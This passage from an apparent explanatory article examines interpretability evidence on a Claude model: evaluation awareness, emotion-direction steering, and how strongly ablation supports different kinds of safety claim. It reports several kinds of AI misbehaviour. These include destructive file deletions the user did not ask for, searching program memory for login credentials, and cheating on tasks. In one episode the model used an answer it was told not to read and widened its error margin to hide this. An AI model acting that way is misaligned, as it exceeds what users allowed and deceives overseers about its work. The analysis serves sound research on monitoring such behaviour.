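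Different methods for detecting the same state can also disagree. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. These descriptions, together with the model's own statements, indicated evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in the automated audits, and in most of those turns the model did not state it. In real coding sessions inside the company, the figure was about 0.3%. A direction built from pairs of test and non-test prompts was only weakly correlated with the descriptions, so at least one method must be a poor measure of evaluation awareness.

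Another analysis studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut real coding sessions off just before such an action, then steered the model as it continued. Steering with directions for positive emotions, such as "peaceful", reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more likely. Directions for negative emotions, such as "paranoia", and for careful personalities, such as "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Positive-emotion directions were also stronger before destructive actions in sessions without steering. This makes it more likely that the directions matter in normal use, although something else could still cause both the stronger directions and the destructive actions.

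Testing a feature at one steering strength and recording only the rate of misaligned actions can mislead. In one session, a model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Adding a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour because the model more often refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also reduced it, but then the model tried ordinary methods and did not consider the search. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of a similar feature increased the misaligned action, while adding more reduced it.

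Anthropic ran these analyses on earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training. A result from one version may therefore not hold for the version that people use.

The most worrying episodes have the least causal evidence. In one, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been instructed not to read. It submitted the answer and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so, but Anthropic does not report steering or ablating them in this episode. The model had written out this reasoning, so a reader of the transcript could detect the concealment without the features.

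### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes two explanations for the emotion results. The first is that the directions represent functional emotions, internal states that influence the model much as emotions influence people. The second is that the model represents aspects of its situation, such as how many options it has left or whether anyone is monitoring it, and the emotion directions reflect these aspects because people describe such situations in emotional language.

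Steering along an emotion direction can change behaviour whether that direction affects behaviour itself or is only a proxy for a situation. Suppose the direction that affects behaviour is (1, 0) and represents the situation, while the emotion direction is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units along the emotion direction adds (3, 4) to the activation, and the 3 units along the situation direction change the behaviour.

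Peiris points out that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, but both reduce destructive actions. This makes sense if both push the model towards treating its situation as risky. Peiris also cites earlier work in which adding a "desperation" direction made a model cheat more on tasks without making its text sound desperate. This argument is weaker, because an internal state could affect what a model does without affecting its tone.

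To distinguish the explanations, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions during the concealment episodes, for which Anthropic reported only SAE features and verbal descriptions. If the emotion directions stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, then something relevant to safety lies outside the emotion directions. If the two rise and fall together, the emotional explanation becomes more plausible. Peiris also suggests running the SAE on the cheating episodes to see whether features for cheating become active before the desperation signal rises.

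The first test would take few resources and show whether a monitor based on emotions can miss concealment. It would not show what causes the other behaviours, because emotions could cause destructive actions without causing concealment. The second test has a similar limit, since a signal can come first without being a cause. Peiris accepts that identifying the right representation would require interventions. One option is to split an emotion direction into the part that overlaps with situational features and the part that doesn't, then steer with each separately. In the two-number example, only the overlapping part would change the behaviour.

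### Four kinds of safety claim

These analyses support claims of very different strength. Anthropic also reports that its comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshots found no features for deception or secrecy that grew, but adds that this doesn't rule out strategic deception. A deception feature that was already strong in the early snapshot would not stand out in such a comparison, and the dictionary may not contain one.

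| Claim | What ablation contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A feature flags a behaviour | Little, because this is a claim about correlation. Ablation can show whether the model also uses the feature. | Rates of false alarms and missed cases on new examples, including cases where the model's text gives no sign of the behaviour |
| Suppressing the feature changes the behaviour | Direct evidence for the edit, prompts and model version tested. If the edit was steering, ablation also shows whether removing the feature is enough. | Matched controls, several strengths, checks for general damage, and realistic prompts |
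| The feature explains the behaviour | Evidence that the behaviour depends on the feature | Evidence that the label is right, and interventions for which rival explanations predict different results |
| No other route to the behaviour exists | If the behaviour continues, either another route exists or the ablation was incomplete. If it stops, the claim gains some support for the prompts tested. | Joint ablations to find backups, tests with other dictionaries, and a search for prompts that bring the behaviour back |
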